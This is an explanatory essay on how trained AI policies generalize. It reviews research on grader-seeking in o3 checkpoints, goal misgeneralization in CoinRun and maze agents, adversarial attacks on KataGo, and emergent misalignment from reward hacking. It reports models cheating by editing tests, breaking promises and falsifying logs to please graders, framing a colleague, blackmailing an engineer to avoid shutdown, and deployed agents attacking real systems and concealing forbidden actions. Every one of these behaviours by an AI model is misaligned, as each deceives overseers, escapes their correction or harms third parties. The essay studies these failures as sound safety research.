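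| What the model learned | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
| Gap | 16 points | 78 points |

At the early checkpoint, the odds of a broken promise were about twice as high when the model believed the grader rewarded finishing. At the late checkpoint, they were about 68 times as high. The same pattern appeared in Log Falsification, where an agent faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports for regulators.

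The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it saw any documents, so the belief that the grader rewards finishing didn't create the dishonesty. It mostly stopped when it learned from its documents that the grader rewards honesty, even though they also stated that the leadership wanted the task finished. Its honesty in that condition seems to have depended on what it thought would score well.

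These numbers come from a single training run, and they don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released because all four checkpoints came before safety training. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as specific to a range of tasks, and they measured it mostly on short coding tasks. A model might think about graders when a coding task resembles its training but follow its ordinary helpful habits in a chat.

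### Other explanations for the increase

Later checkpoints might simply be better at recalling the documents. All the checkpoints could answer direct questions about the documents accurately, but the late checkpoint mentioned the information more often while working. On ten of the task sets, it did so in about 11 percent of the responses with the longest reasoning, compared with 1 percent for the early checkpoint. The increase in the gap remained when the researchers counted only responses that recalled a preference correctly. This is useful evidence against the recall explanation, but the restriction left at most 1.1 percent of the early checkpoint's responses in each of those ten sets.

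A more serious difficulty is that the models hardly ever mentioned what the other authorities wanted. In one response, a late checkpoint recalled that the grader rewards single quotes and used them, without mentioning that OpenAI's leadership wanted double quotes. A model like this isn't knowingly choosing the grader over its developers. It might assume that the two agree, although the opposing documents were supposed to prevent that assumption. Training that makes a model think first of the grader is still a step toward reward-seeking, but it is less alarming than open defiance.

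The honesty test produced at least one example of defiance. A late checkpoint recalled that the leadership regards any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that its work usually had to pass tests, then made the promise and broke it. The researchers say they picked this example for illustration, so it shows that such reasoning occurs but not how often.

The invented preferences may also have been more believable for some authorities than for others. A grader that checks quotation marks is more plausible than a chief executive who cares about them, and the difference might seem larger to a model with more experience of graders. When the researchers asked the models how realistic the documents seemed, the late checkpoint gave slightly lower ratings for every authority, which they consider weak evidence against this explanation. They also suggest a test in which the grader conflicts with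 Python's official style guide, to check that the model isn't just favoring whatever is most closely related to programming, but they haven't run it yet.

Not every measure increased. When the researchers stated the conflict in the prompt, both checkpoints favored the grader, but the late one didn't do so consistently more, and it didn't write about satisfying the grader more often. The researchers conclude that prompts are unreliable, partly because they expected reward-seeking to increase with training. That is a poor reason to reject a measurement, since whether it increases is the question at issue. The reversal in GPT-5.5 after a one-line change is a better reason. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which would have made it respond less to anything in its prompt.

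The case for an increase is good but not conclusive. Better recall alone does not easily explain the honesty result, because the late checkpoint moved so far toward whichever choice it believed the grader rewarded. The same result in a second training run, preferably at another company, would make the case much stronger.

### Models that had learned to cheat

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained separately, by reinforcement learning on coding tasks with flawed tests. Both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. If this was only a narrow habit, it shouldn't have affected how the models built lists after learning what a grader rewards.

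In the version based on gpt-oss-120b, however, the average grader gap for list-building style was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the version based on Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, the gap was 15 points, compared with 2 in the original. The documents never mentioned the models' exploits. Redwood's researchers also had the impression that the gpt-oss model took to cheating more strongly, and it wrote more openly about seeking reward.

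So the gpt-oss model had apparently learned to satisfy graders in general, in addition to learning some ways to cheat. But the comparison can't show that cheating caused this, because the original models hadn't received the same reinforcement learning on tasks with sound tests. Reinforcement learning might increase sensitivity to the grader even when a model rarely cheats. The o3 run is some evidence for this, since Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that successful reward hacking remained very low throughout the training they studied.

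The Kimi result is harder to interpret. Kimi's gap was still small after it had learned to cheat, which would fit a model with mostly narrow habits. But the gap could also have been small because the documents described graders and leaders at OpenAI, and Kimi, a Chinese company's model, may not have treated those as its own.

Finetuning on documents can also change a model in other ways. After this finetuning, the cheating gpt-oss model edited test files in only 2 percent of attempts, no more often than the original model did. It still passed an impossible test in 39 percent of attempts, compared with 16 percent for the original, by writing code that gave the wrong answer the test required. The model had therefore changed its methods but was still cheating when the researchers measured its grader gap.

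### Released models and safety training

Researchers found related evidence by examining the activations of Anthropic's models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. However, a model can be aware of a grader without trying to satisfy it.

For its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic steered the model's activations away from grader awareness in coding environments that were easy to exploit. This reduced some habits that graders probably encourage, and the model earned less reward, so the awareness did influence its behavior. But the steering mostly affected style and presentation, and Anthropic saw no large increase in misaligned behavior. In most cases the awareness seemed to be a passive expectation that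 the work would be scored, though sometimes the model appeared to act deliberately to please the grader. The representations of grader awareness were also less active in ordinary use than in training.

Safety training had very different effects on o3 in different scenarios. The table shows how often Schoen and Nitishinskaya found metagaming at the late checkpoint and in the deployed model:

| Scenario | Late checkpoint | Deployed o3 |
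|---|---|---|
| Log Falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| A coding task that can't be done | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Deliberately scoring low on a test | 23.5% | 54.5% |

In Log Falsification, misaligned actions also fell, from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. The model may have become honest for good reasons, or it may have learned that graders penalize falsified logs and stopped writing about them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet distinguish these possibilities. The method with two copies might help, because a model that is honest for its own reasons should stay honest after learning that the grader rewards something else. The o3 results published so far cover only checkpoints from before safety training.

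### What remains of the executer picture

New information about the grader would not affect a policy that had learned only habits for doing its tasks. The late o3 checkpoint and the cheating gpt-oss model must therefore have learned more than these habits. They represent a grader in some form, and their behavior changes with what they represent it as rewarding. Christiano expected training to strengthen this kind of reasoning, and its growth during training is at least consistent with the toy model in which reward-seeking spreads because it works across many environments.

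But a policy can pursue a grader's approval much as a person pursues food. Training strengthened this drive because satisfying graders led to reward, so with respect to reward, the policy is still executing an adaptation. Unlike a simple habit, though, the drive can extend to a grader the policy has only just learned about and lead it to do things it was never specifically trained to do. In the tests with synthetic documents, the models often used the grader's favorite quotation marks even though nothing rewarded them for it.

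Concern for the grader also seems to compete with other drives. The original gpt-oss-120b has a gap of 33 points, whereas a policy that always follows the grader would have a gap of 100. This result and the large differences between tasks fit a kludge of many influences, in which some kinds of training strengthen concern for the grader.

These results also don't contradict Turner's stricter prediction, because it concerns systems that try to influence the reward signal itself. Breaking a promise in order to finish a task may please a grader, but it doesn't alter how the grader works. The experiments can't show why a model wants to please its grader. A schemer that wanted a high score only to avoid modification would have a large grader gap too, as long as it believed that the grader still had power over it.

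## What trained policies have done in changed conditions

To tell apart policies that behave alike in training, Højmark and colleagues changed what the policies believed. An older method is to change the environment instead. Researchers separate two things that always went together during training and see which one the policy follows.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent that was rewarded only for reaching the coin. In every training level, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. The levels varied a lot in other ways, so the agent couldn't just memorize a route. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided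 the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

*CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, found that a standard agent got the coin in 59 percent of the test levels, while a program that only moved or jumped to the right at random got it in 55.5 percent. The trained agent's small advantage may just reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

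Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to test whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply to the right. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going right. Training had also produced a critic, a second network that estimates how much reward is still to come and helps determine the updates to the policy. The critic gave its highest estimates just to the left of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them. An agent that chose its actions by these estimates would have stopped at the wall or come back to it, so the policy maximized neither the reward nor the critic's estimate of it.

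The reward function was correct, but nobody could have predicted this behavior from it. Someone who knew that the coin was always on the right could have seen that the agent might learn either "get the coin" or "go right". Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favor whichever rule is simpler or gives more frequent feedback, and an agent can make progress by moving right at every step.

The researchers greatly reduced the failure by placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels, and more such levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reported that an agent learned to collect coins anywhere in the level after training with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth.

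*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes such situations using α, the share of training levels in which the intended goal and the substitute lead to different results, and β, the same share after deployment. The danger is greatest when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. Suppose α is 0.02, β is 1, each coin is worth 10 points, and an agent misses 41 percent of the coins that aren't at the end. It then loses an average of 4.1 points per level after deployment but only about 0.08 (0.02 × 0.41 × 10) in training, so developers who looked only at the training score would hardly notice the problem.

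### Mazes, gems and keys

Some failures were harder to predict, even with full knowledge of the training data. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Training hadn't favored color over shape, so the preference must have come from the way the network learns. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how well agents' training history and behavior in familiar environments predict what they will do in new ones, using agents trained to pursue one object or two different objects in succession.

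Another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, which Barnett had suggested in 2019, closely resembles the sugar example. An agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. The test reversed this ratio, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it already had.

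These agents clearly weren't helpless, but "competent" needs a definition if researchers are to distinguish a wrong goal from a breakdown. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path τ:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

The first sum covers possible reward functions R and measures how likely the path would be if the agent were pursuing one of them. The second covers "devices" d, policies that needn't aim at anything. η is how plausible each reward function or device was beforehand. A failure counts as goal misgeneralization if the policy earns little reward and p_agt is greater than p_dev.

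This definition of goal-directedness was tested in a small grid world. One policy reliably walked to where the goal used to be, and its calculated probability of being goal-directed was over 99.9 percent. Another had memorized a route and got stuck when its starting point changed, and its probability was only about 7 percent. Because the definition considers a policy's paths and not what happens inside the network, a policy with a few fixed rules, like Barnett's spacecraft, could also count as goal-directed. The probability is also very hard to compute in anything much larger than a grid world.

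### A maze agent with two goals

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find a piece of cheese that was always in or near the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was somewhere else, one of these agents went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) tried to find out what determined which one it went to.

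The study covered about 5,000 mazes in which the agent reached a square where the route to the cheese split from the route to the corner. Predicting "cheese" every time would have been right in 71.4 percent of them. A statistical model was right in 82.4 percent using three distances: from the corner to the cheese, from the split to the cheese in a straight line, and from the split to the cheese in steps through the maze. The straight-line distance mattered even after accounting for the number of steps. So cheese just behind a wall could attract the agent more than cheese that was the same number of steps away but farther in a straight line.

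An agent that calculated how far it had to travel to reach the cheese would not need the straight-line distance. The result fits shard theory, which holds, for example, that a child wants juice more when the pouch is in view. Turner, who co-wrote the study, had predicted this kind of dependence on context. But the model based on three distances still predicted the agent's choice incorrectly in more than one maze in six, so those distances don't fully explain its choices.

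Mini and colleagues could partly control the agent by changing the network's activations. In a layer about halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. When the researchers replaced these channels' activations with those from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the agent's preferred move at the dividing square changed in 40 percent of cases. Activations from a different maze with the cheese in the same place changed it in only 11 percent. In many mazes, the researchers could send the agent to a new location by changing one of the layer's 32,768 activations.

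The researchers couldn't send the agent everywhere, though. Moving the real cheese still worked better than editing all 11 channels, which suggests that the network had other ways of tracking cheese that they hadn't found. They also knew about the agent's odd behavior before they started. Someone without that clue would have had more trouble deciding what to look for in the network.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak play

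The strongest programs for the board game Go fail differently, because their goal remains correct. KataGo, the best open-source one, combines a neural network with search, as AlphaZero does, so it is an objective maximizer.

Researchers trained an adversary to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program. The adversary lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then captures the ring because KataGo doesn't respond to the threat in time. The adversary won 97 percent of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move, yet it loses to human amateurs. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), the attack can succeed even when KataGo examines 10 million positions per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

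The Go program KataGo's network badly misjudges ring-shaped groups of stones, and enormous amounts of search didn't reliably make up for it. This limits Gwern's argument that a longer search corrects errors in a program's learned evaluations. A system can maximize an objective in the full sense and still fail because of a heuristic inside it.

People can learn to defend against the ring attack quickly, so it seemed likely that KataGo could too. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses:

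| Defense | Against known attacks | Against newly trained attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Start some practice games from hand-made ring positions | Never loses to the original adversary | Loses up to 92% of games |
| Alternate nine times between training an attacker and a defender | The final defender beats all the earlier attackers | Loses 81% of games with a moderate search |
| Use a transformer in place of the usual image-processing network | Loses 2.5% of games to the original adversary | Loses 78% of games |

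The attackers needed much less computing power than the defenders. The one that won 92 percent of its games used 8 percent as much computation as the defense, and the one that won 81 percent used less than 5 percent. Most attackers won with a variation on the ring. One instead got the program to give away two stones for no good reason, then used a rule against repeating positions to stop it from recapturing.

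The defenses did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81 percent of games against the defender trained nine times won only 4 percent when that defender searched eight times as many positions. But another attacker still won 42 percent against a defender that searched far longer. The third defense, a transformer, had the same weakness, which ruled out the earlier network's architecture as the explanation. Tseng and colleagues now suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program practices against an opponent that shares its blind spots.

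In CoinRun, the agent learned to look for coins in general when the coin was moved in 2 percent of training levels. KataGo trained on many examples of rings but learned to handle only those rings, not the next kind. The Go programs also faced an opponent that was searching for cases their training had missed. Most changes in conditions don't involve such an opponent, but some users do try thousands of ways to get around a deployed language model's rules.

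### From cheating on tests to other misbehavior

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests also misbehaved on tests that had nothing to do with code. They taught the model about some exploits, either in its prompt or by training it on synthetic documents, and then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic had used for real models. After learning to cheat, the model cooperated with malicious people, sabotaged safety research and pretended to be better aligned than it was.

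A small change in the training prompt, called inoculation prompting, prevented most of this. When the prompt described the exploits as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the misbehavior didn't spread. Both versions of the model were rewarded for cheating, and they differed mainly in what the prompt implied about it. The difference in results is hard to explain if training only strengthens actions, or only strengthens an interest in reward. The usual explanation is that the model was trained on many texts in which cheating goes with bad character, so rewarding cheating also strengthens bad character.

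Three groups then tried to reproduce the effect in open models, with different results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute trained four models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families. The models could cheat in three ways, for example by ending the program before the tests had run, and most of the models learned to cheat. But their misbehavior elsewhere was inconsistent, and much of it appeared in one evaluation.

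In that test, the model works as a trading assistant whose role will grow if one more human colleague is caught breaking the rules, and the model can invent a violation. One run of the smallest Olmo model framed the colleague 65 percent of the time, and a second run with the same settings did so 39 percent of the time. On most other tests, both runs misbehaved in at most 10 percent of cases. Some of the smallest model's misbehavior may not have come from cheating, because a version that had no way to cheat also shifted toward misbehavior. In one setting, the largest GPT-OSS model became slightly better behaved.

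The group also found that some models cheated while writing that they were solving the problem properly. This was more common when training included a penalty for moving too far from the original model. A monitor that relied on the written reasoning would have missed this cheating.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect in Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and repeated the training five times. Misbehavior rose at about the time the model learned to cheat, and it didn't rise in runs where the model never did. Inoculation prompting worked here too.

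They then tried to protect the model in advance by training it on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to describe cheating favorably, even when they argued with it. But after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models trained without the documents. On their scale of misalignment, the four runs with the documents scored from 0.37 to 0.55, and the five without them scored from 0.25 to 0.36. There are 126 ways to choose four runs out of nine, so if the documents made no difference, those four would have had a 1 in 126 chance of scoring highest.

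A policy's stated views can be a poor guide to its behavior. Every test of the model's opinions suggested that the documents had worked, but their effect on its behavior was the opposite of what those tests predicted. The documents may also have strengthened the link between cheating and misbehavior just by discussing cheating so much.

Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found almost no spread from cheating to broader misbehavior. They started from gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, the two models whose cheating versions Højmark and colleagues examined. They used a much wider range of coding tasks and didn't tell the models about any exploits beforehand. The models found many exploits themselves. One replaced the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reported success. The trained models also cheated more in unfamiliar settings,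 such as a chess game against a strong engine, but they scored close to zero on the tests of broader misbehavior that Anthropic had used.

Yudelson and Ivanov tried to make the cheating spread into general bad behavior. Partway through training, they added a prompt that forbade cheating and called it evil, on the theory that a model that learned to ignore the prompt might learn to be bad in general. The model briefly cheated less, then resumed, and nothing else changed. Both models do become broadly misaligned when researchers train them directly on examples of bad behavior.

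Their explanation is that the models learned a collection of exploits and only a weak drive to use them. In one maze task, the model could have exploited a flaw in the file that computed its reward. It did so the few times it came across the file, but it rarely looked for it. This fits a heuristic policy better than a determined reward-seeker. Højmark and colleagues' large grader gap for a cheating gpt-oss model suggests the opposite, though a model may care about a grader's known preferences without searching hard for new ways to please it.

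Nobody has established which difference between these experiments matters. It could be the model, the variety of exploits, or whether the model first learned about cheating from documents or prompts. Anthropic and the UK group both saw some spread without documents, so the last explanation can be complete only if prompts have the same effect as documents. For now, a developer whose model has learned to cheat can't tell in advance whether it has learned anything worse.

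### Alignment training that does and doesn't carry over

The same problem affects training meant to make models behave well. In 2025, Anthropic tested models in fictional dilemmas, including one in which an AI agent can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22 percent of trials across three such tests. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this to its safety training, nearly all of which consisted of ordinary chats without the tools that an agent uses to act. They think that in the dilemmas, the model fell back on what it had learned from stories about AI. It behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

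They compared several remedies:

| Additional training | Misbehavior in the dilemmas |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| The same, with responses that discuss the ethics more fully | 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of this improved data | about 1% |
| Chats in which a user has a dilemma and the AI gives advice | about 1% |

The advice data differed most from the tests, because the user had to decide what to do and the model had no tools. It worked as well as the large set of dilemmas, which was 28 times its size, and the model trained on it did better on a broader audit of misbehavior. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests did little to improve results on such audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later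 Claude Opus 4.5.

The dilemmas seem to have taught the model a heuristic with a narrow trigger, something like "don't blackmail people in scenes like this one". The advice seems to have taught it something that applied more widely. But the difference between good and bad data can be subtle. When Kutasov and colleagues left out a last step, in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's written principles more closely, the misbehavior rate was 19 percent instead of 1 percent. They discovered this by testing, and they don't claim to fully understand why their methods work.

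Another successful method used documents about those principles, together with stories in which AIs behave admirably. Enough of this material reduced the rate of blackmail in a different model from 65 to 19 percent. The benefit survived later reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behavior. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods wouldn't necessarily stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

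Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught gpt-oss-20b a set of rules that included avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation, then rewarded it for breaking them. When the model hadn't been taught the rules, training on coding tasks with flawed tests raised its rate of cheating on new coding problems from 3 to 38 percent. Models that had learned the rules also learned to cheat, although they still cheated less on short writing tasks that didn't resemble the new training.

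In another experiment, the models received rewards for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems. After 60 steps of training, the original model gave harmful answers 82 percent of the time and the models with rules 60 percent. After 120 steps there was little difference. The rules did change the models' reasoning. In 92 percent of their harmful answers, the models with rules first argued that the rules didn't apply, for instance because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original model did this in 34 percent of its harmful answers. A rule gives little protection if a policy can argue that it doesn't apply, and such a rule may also make the policy's behavior harder to judge from its stated principles.

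Anthropic's assessment has become less hopeful since May. Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability there, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts (Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*). This is consistent with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who found several kinds of training that failed to carry over before they found some that did.

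By then, Claude and other systems had also failed outside the laboratory. They had directed cyberattacks at real people and systems, and had tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Khursheed and colleagues mention a Claude model that kept attacking real targets after arguing that they were simulated, and OpenAI agents that attacked the servers of the AI company Hugging Face despite noting in their reasoning that this was out of bounds. Anthropic couldn't find a single cause for its models' behavior, and admitted that its tests before release hadn't revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behavior, including a hacking exercise that the model can solve only by attacking something it isn't allowed to attack.

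### Comparing the cases

The table below shows when someone could first reasonably have foreseen each failure, whether the policy stayed competent, and how much harm the failure did. The first of these is a matter of judgment, since almost anything looks foreseeable afterward.

| Failure | What could have revealed it | Competent? | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun agent runs past the coin | The training data showed the risk, and a test showed which rule the agent had learned | Yes | Lost points |
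| Agent collects useless keys | The training data showed the risk, and a test confirmed it | Yes | Lost time |
| Agent prefers the yellow gem to the red line | Only a test | Yes | None |
| Maze agent goes to the corner | The training data showed the risk, and tests showed when it happened | Mostly | Missed cheese |
| KataGo loses its ring of stones | Only a test, with an opponent trained to find the weakness | Not in these positions | Lost games |
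| Models cheat on flawed coding tests | The reward | Yes | Useless code |
| Cheating spreads to other misbehavior | Only tests, with results that vary by model | Yes | Simulated, but serious if real |
| Claude Sonnet 4 resorts to blackmail | The training data showed a gap, and a test showed what the model did there | Yes | Simulated, but serious if real |
| Claude models attack real systems | Tests before release missed how serious it was | Yes | Real |

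Only the cheating could have been predicted from the reward alone, and it is also the only case where the policy did what the reward favored. In about half of the cases, the training data showed where trouble might arise, because two things had always occurred together or because a kind of situation was missing. Finding out what the policy would do there took a test, and the network's internals didn't provide the first warning in any of these cases. This supports the argument that heuristic policies are hard to predict from their objective. More hopefully, anyone who studied the training data carefully would often have known which test to run.

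Apart from KataGo, the policies in the table kept most of their skills when conditions changed. The amount of harm depended mainly on what a policy was able to affect. A coding agent with internet access can hurt people in ways that an agent running past a coin can't, even if both are following a rule that worked in training. The cases don't show whether maximizers would have been safer or more dangerous, because only KataGo is clearly a maximizer, and the worst it could do was lose a game.

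All these cases are in the table because something went wrong. Langosco and colleagues designed their environments to separate goals that coincided in training, and Tseng and colleagues trained attackers to win. The table can't show how often policies fail in new conditions, and it probably makes failures look more surprising than they usually are, because researchers rarely write papers about failures that everyone expected. The record of cheating and its spread has a similar bias. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's results said that several groups had privately tried to produce the spread by reinforcement learning, failed, and never published. To estimate how often cheating spreads, researchers would have to choose the models and tests before they knew the results, and report every result.

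## Whether failures are scattered or systematic

Most of the policies in the last section failed in a consistent direction, whereas Sohl-Dickstein had predicted in 2023 that capable systems would more often fail by undermining their own efforts. One way to test this is to ask a model the same question many times and see whether it keeps making the same mistake. Hägele, Gema, Sohl-Dickstein and two others did this with language models in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026).

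### Measuring error-incoherence

They split a model's average error on a question into two parts. Bias is the error of its average answer, and variance is how much its individual answers spread around that average:

error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error

It is 0 if the model gives the same wrong answer every time, and close to 1 if nearly all the error comes from differences between attempts.

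To apply this to a multiple-choice question, we can write each answer as a list of numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for each of the others. Let y be the list for the correct answer, f the list for one attempt, and f̄ the average over all attempts. Then

E‖y − f‖² = ‖y − f̄‖² + E‖f − f̄‖²

The left side is the average error, and the terms on the right are squared bias and variance. Suppose the correct answer is A and a model tries the question ten times:

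| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| B ten times | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B four times, C three times, D three times | 1.34 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| A six times, B four times | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| A nine times, B once | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The best model in the table has the highest error-incoherence. In this version of the measure, a model that never chooses the right answer always scores below 0.5. A high score on a question therefore means that the model sometimes gets it right, which is different from acting at random.

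### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, all now more than a year old. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), exam questions from many subjects (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified), and questions about a model's own attitudes, such as whether it would accept being switched off. They collected at least 30 samples per question. For the exams, they made three attempts with each of ten sets of worked examples in the prompt.

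In the software tasks, each unit test was scored separately. If a test passes in 24 of 30 runs, its average result is 0.8, so the squared bias is 0.2² = 0.04 and the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Error-incoherence is again 0.16 / (0.04 + 0.16) = 0.8.

Their most robust finding is that error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, on all the tasks and with all the frontier models. In one example, Sonnet 4 was repeatedly asked a question about being disconnected and switched between two answers on almost every attempt. The researchers chose this example because it was among the most variable, but it shows that a single answer about self-preservation can be poor evidence of a stable drive.

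Model size had a less consistent effect. The researchers grouped the MMLU questions by difficulty, using how long one Qwen3 model reasoned about each question as a proxy. As the Qwen3 models got larger, error-incoherence fell on the easy questions and rose on the hardest. Bias fell at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell more slowly on the hard questions. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on MMLU, while Meta's Llama 3 models didn't become more incoherent on the hardest group.

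A larger model can behave less erratically overall even when variance makes up a larger share of its error. In an invented example, a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.30, so its error-incoherence is 0.5. A larger model has a squared bias of 0.05 and a variance of 0.10, so its error-incoherence is higher, at 0.67, but it makes a third as much scattered error and a sixth as much systematic error as the small model.

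### Training a network to be an optimizer

Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to imitate an optimizer, a program that repeatedly moves a point toward the minimum of a function. The function was

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

Here x is the current point, b is the point where the function is lowest, and A is a matrix that makes the slope steeper in some directions than others. The optimizer took steps of a fixed length in the steepest downhill direction. The researchers recorded 20,000 of its paths and trained networks with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to predict each step. They then ran each network on its own for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points.

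Bias would dominate a network's error if it reliably pursued the wrong objective, while variance would dominate if it pursued the right one unreliably. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, so the researchers concluded that the networks learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably.

This is limited evidence about misaligned goals because every training path led to the same minimum, so the data contained no competing target like CoinRun's end wall. As a critic pointed out, the smaller networks' bias also came at least partly from their inability to follow the path, which is different from having another goal. The networks made no random choices in this test, so the variance came from differences between starting points, not from repeated attempts at one problem.

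### Criticisms and revisions

In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong writer RobertM objected that the measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. By that measure, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is extremely incoherent, although it hardly ever makes mistakes, and a broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent.

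One of the researchers replied that the nearly perfect model would still be better off than a model with consistent errors, because any wrong goal it pursued would change from one attempt to the next. This is true of the errors the measure covers. But a model can have stable goals and still make small random mistakes while pursuing them, just as a chess player who always wants to win may blunder in different ways.

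Another commenter pointed out that the best strategy is sometimes random. A perfect player of rock paper scissors chooses at random, making each move a third of the time, and this doesn't mean the player's goals are incoherent. The tests avoided this problem by using tasks with a known correct outcome, but it would matter in competitive or exploratory tasks.

The link with length may also arise because models reason for longer about harder questions. Harder questions cause more mistakes, which is why one commenter considered the link obvious, but a model can make more mistakes by repeating the same one. In the table above, a model that answers B four times in ten has a lower error-incoherence than one that answers B once. Difficulty could still explain the link if the remaining errors on an easy exam come from a few fixed misconceptions, while on a hard exam the model switches between two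 answers to most questions.

To hold difficulty constant, the researchers compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence. A critic suggested that a short argument may be able to support only one or two of the answers, while a longer one can support more. The variation would then come from the question rather than from long reasoning making models erratic.

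Experiments that directly change how long a model reasons give mixed results. In earlier research that Hägele and colleagues cite, artificially extending a model's reasoning made its output more variable. But when Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4. The correlation between reasoning length and inconsistent errors seems solid, but its cause is unclear.

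RobertM also argued that the results don't support the researchers' conclusion that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of an unintended goal. A schemer that made only ordinary random mistakes during tests would have scattered failures and seem friendly. One of the researchers replied that a schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an unwanted outcome. That is right, but only if the measurement includes a situation in which the schemer does this.

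A more sympathetic commenter argued that a very capable model with a wrong goal should usually know how to achieve it, and so should fail consistently. Scattered failures are then some evidence that a model is not of this kind. The same commenter thought this was extremely weak evidence about much more capable AI, which seems about right.

The researchers also argued that AIs won't become optimizers without considerable effort. Language models are dynamical systems, meaning that each state leads to the next by some rule, and systems that optimize a fixed quantity are a tiny fraction of all dynamical systems. RobertM answered that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English. One of the researchers agreed and said the point was that every useful property takes work. But AI companies are already doing a lot of that work, so we can't use this argument to predict how close to optimizers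 their models will get.

The researchers accepted some of the criticism. In the abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI*, they renamed the measure from "incoherence" to "error-incoherence". They also rewrote parts of their blog post, which one of them admitted had been hasty and in places sloppy. The new version describes the findings as "a piece of evidence" about future failures and includes a paragraph on the method's limits. Tech Policy Press' *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* also called for closer scrutiny, because the claim that advanced AI will fail unpredictably was about to enter debates about governance.

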